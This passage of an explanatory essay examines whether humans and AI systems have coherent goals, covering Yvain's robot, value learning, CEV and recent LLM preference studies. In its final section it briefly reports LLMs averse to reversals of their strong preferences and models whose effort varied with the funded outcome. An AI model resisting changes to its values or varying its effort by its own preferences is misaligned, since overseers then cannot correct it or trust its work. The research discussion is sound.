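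Experiments on "choice blindness" seem to offer stronger support for Yvain, although a 2025 study may weaken it. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. They pointed out the swap in only 13 per cent of cases, and often gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on a computer with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them, and participants often recognised afterwards that they had noticed a swap without mentioning it. Their explanations may therefore have come more from politeness or confusion than from not knowing which face they had chosen.

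Memory is less reliable. *'I would not have done that'* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments with 500 people that participants selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes. When recalling a past decision, they combined what they remembered with what they thought they would have decided and what they would decide now. This is close to the guesswork Yvain describes, although they also drew on real memories.

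Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people miss many of their own mental processes because they are attending to something else. The title refers to an experiment in which viewers absorbed in a task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. If he is right, training could make some of these processes conscious, though he acknowledges that the evidence is mostly indirect.

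### The burning building and cryonics

In *Secrets of the eliminati*, Yvain asks what happens to goals if there is no soul to have them. A reductionist explains a goal as made of smaller parts, such as lines of code in a utility-maximizing machine or a pattern of neurons in a brain. An eliminativist thinks that nothing in a person corresponds to a goal, and that goals appear only when an observer generalises about behaviour. Yvain takes the eliminativist view of the blue-minimizing robot.

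Yvain's example is cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Its supporters sometimes argue that anyone who would run from a burning building must strongly dislike death, so someone who would run but calls cryonics selfish must be lying about accepting death, perhaps to fit in. Yvain points out that one could equally well argue the reverse, that anyone who turns down cryonics can't fear death much and so has little reason to run from the fire.

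Both versions assume that a single preference about death lies behind every decision. Yvain thinks it more likely that people have separate tendencies. They flee a burning building, but thinking about old age doesn't make them buy cryonics. They then guess their opinion of death from what they do, and perhaps change some of their behaviour to match that guess.

A commenter suggested that people do have preferences, and perhaps want to live but also want to conform and to put things off. In a fire, little competes with the wish to live, while with cryonics the wishes to conform and to delay both count against signing up. A simpler explanation is that running out of a burning building usually works, whereas nobody has yet been revived after cryonic preservation, so a person with one constant dislike of death could reasonably do the first and decline the second. Evidence would favor Yvain's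 view over these explanations only if someone turned down cryonics even when it was cheap, respectable and known to work.

Yvain makes the same claim about everyday habits. Someone who eats at six every evening can say "I prefer to eat dinner at 6", but Yvain thinks this only summarises their behaviour and doesn't explain it. Yvain would reserve the word "preference" for tendencies that a person has adjusted to fit together.

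### Are goals only a useful fiction?

Readers noticed that the essay's idea resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett was more willing than Yvain to call those beliefs and desires real. He held that anything this strategy predicts reliably and in detail has them, because being predictable in this way is all that having them involves.

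One reader thought this resemblance was a problem for Yvain. Someone taking the intentional stance attributes beliefs and goals together, so if goals are only a convenient fiction, beliefs should be too. The reader had been trying to find out the truth about the robot, which requires both a goal and some beliefs, and now seemed to have neither. The reader also suggested that if people don't meet a strict definition of having goals, such as the one in formal utility theory, we could drop the definition.

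Yvain extends the argument to beliefs. A man who is sure there are no ghosts may still be frightened in a haunted house at midnight. Yvain thinks it is a mistake to ask whether he *really* believes in ghosts. Saying he doesn't is rewarding because it makes him feel intelligent and modern, while staying near a creaking staircase is punishing because it scares him.

By this reasoning, Yvain's thesis is also just a thought that reward has strengthened. It can still be true, because reinforcement can favour true thoughts when false ones lead to unpleasant surprises. But a thought that lasts because it fits the facts, and that guides what someone expects, meets every requirement for a belief. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that there are no beliefs or goals at all, but does little to weaken the milder claim that they guide us in some situations and not in others, which is closer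 to what the essay says about approved goals.

Other readers argued that something can be real even if it is visible only at a high level. No single bit in an image file makes a particular pixel red, but the pixel is still red. A preference could be spread across the brain in the same way and still explain what a person does. Another reader was willing to give up the concept of preferences if an eliminativist could supply a model that predicted people better, and demanded to see one.

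This is a good reply to the claim that preferences are unreal because nobody can point to one in the brain. Yvain's better argument is that a supposed preference often leads to wrong predictions when the situation changes. That has to be checked for each preference, and even a preference for dinner at six could pass. If a canteen starts opening at seven instead of six, a woman who ate at six only because it opened then will eat at seven. But if she brings sandwiches so that she can still eat at six, a preference for that time explains why she brought them, which a record of her past dinners would not have predicted.

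## What weak goals mean for value learning, CEV and goal-directed AI

Yvain's essay doesn't discuss how to build AI, but a commenter raised the question under a later post, *Secrets of the eliminati*. The commenter said that eliminativism may help us predict people, but we can't use it to work out what to do, or what utility function to give a "Friendly AI", LessWrong's term for a powerful AI that acts in humanity's interests. Yvain replied that the same is true of evolutionary psychology, which had still been useful because it gave people good reasons to stop looking for a universal moral law that every mind could discover. One common proposal for Friendly AI was to find out what people prefer and then do it. Yvain said that if coherent human preferences don't exist, that is important to know, though the serious researchers probably never expected the job to be so easy.

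Other readers disagreed about how much trouble this would cause. One compared "human preferences" to "my left hand", which sheds skin and has no exact boundary but is still a useful concept. Another enjoyed food, disliked exercise and wanted to be attractive, so he expected that an AI asked to help him would answer "which you?" Someone replied that the AI could invent a drug that let him eat freely and stay slim, explain the consequences and offer it to him. He objected that whether to take the drug could become a new conflict, since some people refuse medical treatment on principle.

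### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what people want from what they do and say. Under the same post, a reader asked whether someone could work out the goal of Connect Four by watching enough games, without knowing the rules. One suggestion was to try every possible goal, starting with the simplest, until one generated the observed moves. Another reader noted that the final move always makes a row of four, but left open how an observer would tell whether this wins or loses the game.

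Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that problems like these are general. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a policy π, which gives an action for every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if *p*(*R*) = π.

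Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can't recover the reward function, because every reward function fits with some planner. At least three very different pairs fit the blue-minimizing robot's policy:

- A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the robot gets 1 point for following the policy and 0 for anything else.
- A perfectly perverse planner always takes the action with the lowest reward, and the robot loses 1 point for following the policy and 0 for anything else.
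- A planner that ignores rewards produces the policy whatever the reward function, which can be zero everywhere.

The onlookers' theory that the robot gets a reward for reducing the amount of blue in the world also fits its behavior, as long as they assume its planner makes the specific mistakes about holograms and lenses that would produce that behavior.

These explanations predict the same behaviour but imply different things about how to help the robot. A helper should keep its laser charged if it is a perfect planner, but disconnect the laser if it is perfectly perverse. If the robot ignores rewards, it has no goal that a helper could help it achieve.

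Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *K*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Let *p*<sub>π</sub> be the planner that ignores rewards, and let (*p*, *R*) be any other pair that fits. Then:

*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a*, because applying *p* to *R* produces the policy.

*K*(*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0) ≤ *K*(π) + *b*, because this pair is just the policy with a zero reward attached.

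Therefore *K*(*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b*.

In any reasonable programming language, *a* and *b* are small, so no explanation can be much simpler than the one that ignores rewards. The explanation with a perfect planner is about as simple, because its reward function only restates the policy, just as a utility function can be written to make any behaviour utility-maximizing. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a couple of minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

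A realistic explanation of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include how far this effect moved each person from the price they really wanted to pay. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their case is an informal argument, not a proof.

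The result also limits what Yvain can claim. A planner that ignores rewards is a behavior-executor, so observing people's behavior can't prove either that they have goals or that they are behavior-executors.

### Assumptions that would help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

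Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). If β is zero, choices are random, and as β grows, people almost always choose the best option. A positive β rules out the perverse planner. But this model treats mistakes as random, so a dieter who gives in to a cookie every night appears to care more about cookies than about the diet.

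In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan, Carroll and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. An AI would then expect habits and shortcuts, and give more weight to decisions made after long thought. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that explaining our biases as good solutions to our ancestors' problems assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

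If Yvain is right that approved goals have little influence on behaviour, an AI that learns mainly from behaviour will mostly learn about urges and habits. To learn what people approve of, it would need to assume that their considered judgements count for more than their actions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) made an assumption of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, seven years before Yvain's essay. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought longer, and were more like who they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred would not just hand him box A.

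In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants in the extrapolated sense. Like Yvain, he gives priority to the desires a person endorses.

CEV doesn't assume that people are already coherent. Yudkowsky wrote that any given human is "inconsistent under reflection" and described three ways extrapolation can go badly. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable. "Muddle" means it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

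All three reduce what the AI may do, and they limit positive action more than prevention. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down or call a programmer instead of guessing. So weak and inconsistent goals would not refute CEV, but an AI following it might do very little.

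### Bob's two prison sentences

Yvain offers a substitute for preferences in *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, the last post in the sequence. In his example, Bob thinks a homeless man who steals $1,000 should get ten years in prison. Later, having forgotten this answer, Bob says a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000 should get five. If he is shown both answers together, he will probably decide that he was prejudiced and give the larger theft the longer sentence.

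An equation could describe Bob's original answers, perhaps with terms for the thief's wealth, Bob's hunger and his team's latest result. Yvain won't call this equation a preference, because Bob would be horrified by it and would have brain surgery to remove it. Yvain says instead that Bob has several tendencies, including one towards each original answer and others towards fairness and consistency. Bob reaches reflective equilibrium when he has adjusted his conflicting judgements until they fit together. Yvain calls a tendency that survives this adjustment "about as close to a preference as you're going to get", but adds that it still won't automatically motivate Bob.

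One commenter suggested that Bob might imagine the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If so, his original answers could reflect a reasonable view that violent crime is worse, and an AI would be wrong to correct them just to make them consistent. The AI would have to ask Bob what he had imagined.

Bob's new answers are in equilibrium only for now, since another case or argument could upset them. Philosophers usually use "reflective equilibrium" for a temporary state like this, but writers on LessWrong often mean the final state a person would reach after considering every relevant argument. CEV needs something closer to a final equilibrium, and nobody has shown that everyone has exactly one. Bob, for example, could remove his inconsistency either by giving the manager twenty years or by reducing the homeless man's sentence to a month. If he had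 just read about a pensioner ruined by fraud, he would probably choose the longer sentence for the manager, and that choice could then influence how he judges the next case.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people judge their own values, and that hearing an argument can change their minds about which choice is rational. These are short-term effects, and the differences might disappear after years of reflection. Yudkowsky has allowed for reflection to have several outcomes. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes combining the "possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and acting on whatever has the most coherent support among them.

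### Asking people what they want

In a comment on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, one reader argued that people differ from the robot because we can ask them what they want. If asked a confusing question about his values, he would say that he had some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. On this view, extrapolation means putting the question to whomever the person would choose to answer it, rather than working out what their behaviour seems to aim at and doing it better. He saw nothing irrational in preferring something other than what his past actions suggest.

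One reply was that this would produce very diverse values, because people's philosophical intuitions differ more than their basic desires. In another, a robot also asks to defer to a wiser self, then goes back to shooting at blue objects. Its request is just another output of its program, so treating that request as authoritative is a normative assumption. The assumption is easier to defend for people, who sometimes change what they do after thinking about what they want.

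Yvain thought that advanced technology could make such answers far more powerful. If almost omnipotent machines obeyed typed commands, people could get what they approve of without needing willpower. Typing a command, like pressing a button, takes almost no effort, so a person could learn Swahili by typing one sentence.

However, Yvain's argument also depends on commands having no history of reward. A machine that delivered whatever people asked for would soon start rewarding those commands, and ordering a cookie would take no more effort than ordering a Swahili lesson. If Byrnes is right that people endorse roughly what their friends and idols would admire, they might also ask for things more because they want to be admired than because they would enjoy them.

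Some AI systems use a large language model (LLM) to estimate a person's preferences, such as how much they would pay for a particular flight, instead of asking the person directly. They then fit a utility function to these estimates and act on it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. This is evidence about the models' judgements, not about people's preferences, but an AI using this method could act on a coherent ranking that neither the person nor the model has.

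### An alternative to satisfying preferences

Tan and colleagues argue that an AI should not aim to satisfy preferences, except in narrow tasks. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, which sometimes give no overall ranking. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find neither option better than the other. Preferences also change, sometimes because people adapt to oppression or addiction, so satisfying their current preferences may not help them.

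They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles rather than try to satisfy preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. A general assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. They still consider it reasonable to learn a reward function for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh cost against quality or time against comfort.

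This proposal doesn't require Bob to have a complete and stable set of preferences. But a good assistant would still need to know when to follow his instructions and when to question them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes in someone's values from illegitimate ones. An assistant that helped Bob reconsider his prison sentences would face that problem.

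### Do AI systems have weak goals too?

LLMs acquire their behaviour through training, and no line of their code specifies a goal, so researchers have to look for goals in what the models do.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found signs of increasingly coherent preferences. They took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), fitted so that

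P(the model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

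The team also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. This resembles Yvain's requirement that an agent guard its goals, but the models only ranked descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted similar rankings for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other LLMs judged 8,400 pairs of these pieces without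 being told which outcome was at stake. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce.

The models were capable of better work, since versions written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. They also did worse when the prize would fund something harmful, so the consequences had some effect. The rankings resemble Yvain's approved goals, which people sincerely hold but may do little about. A less interesting explanation is that a good assistant should work equally hard whichever cause gets the money. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their actions much better than their stated preferences did.

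Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' mistakes instead of their preferences. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high bias, while one whose wrong answers keep changing has high variance. The team calls variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

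Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The team concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a goal their developers specified badly.

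RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, while a larger one has 0.01 for both. Error-incoherence rises from 10 to 50 per cent, although the larger model is no more erratic and its total error is a fifth as large. RobertM also pointed out that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments.

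A member of the team agreed that the original term, "incoherence", had confused readers and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Another co-author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, defended the approach, arguing that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments.

The two lines of research are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently in one-word answers and still make unpredictable mistakes during a long task. Error-incoherence also doesn't show whether a model has a goal in Yvain's sense, since a model may repeat a wrong answer because it misunderstands the question, and a model with a stable goal may pursue it clumsily. Zhou and Ackerman came closer to Yvain's test by checking whether a preference still guided the model in a new setting, and found that it did not.

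Weak goals would not necessarily make an AI safe. One commenter on RobertM's post thought that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable. The commenter expected an AI much more capable than humans to be dangerous even if its projects didn't serve a single purpose. Another noted that AI companies are trying to make their models stay coherent over longer tasks.
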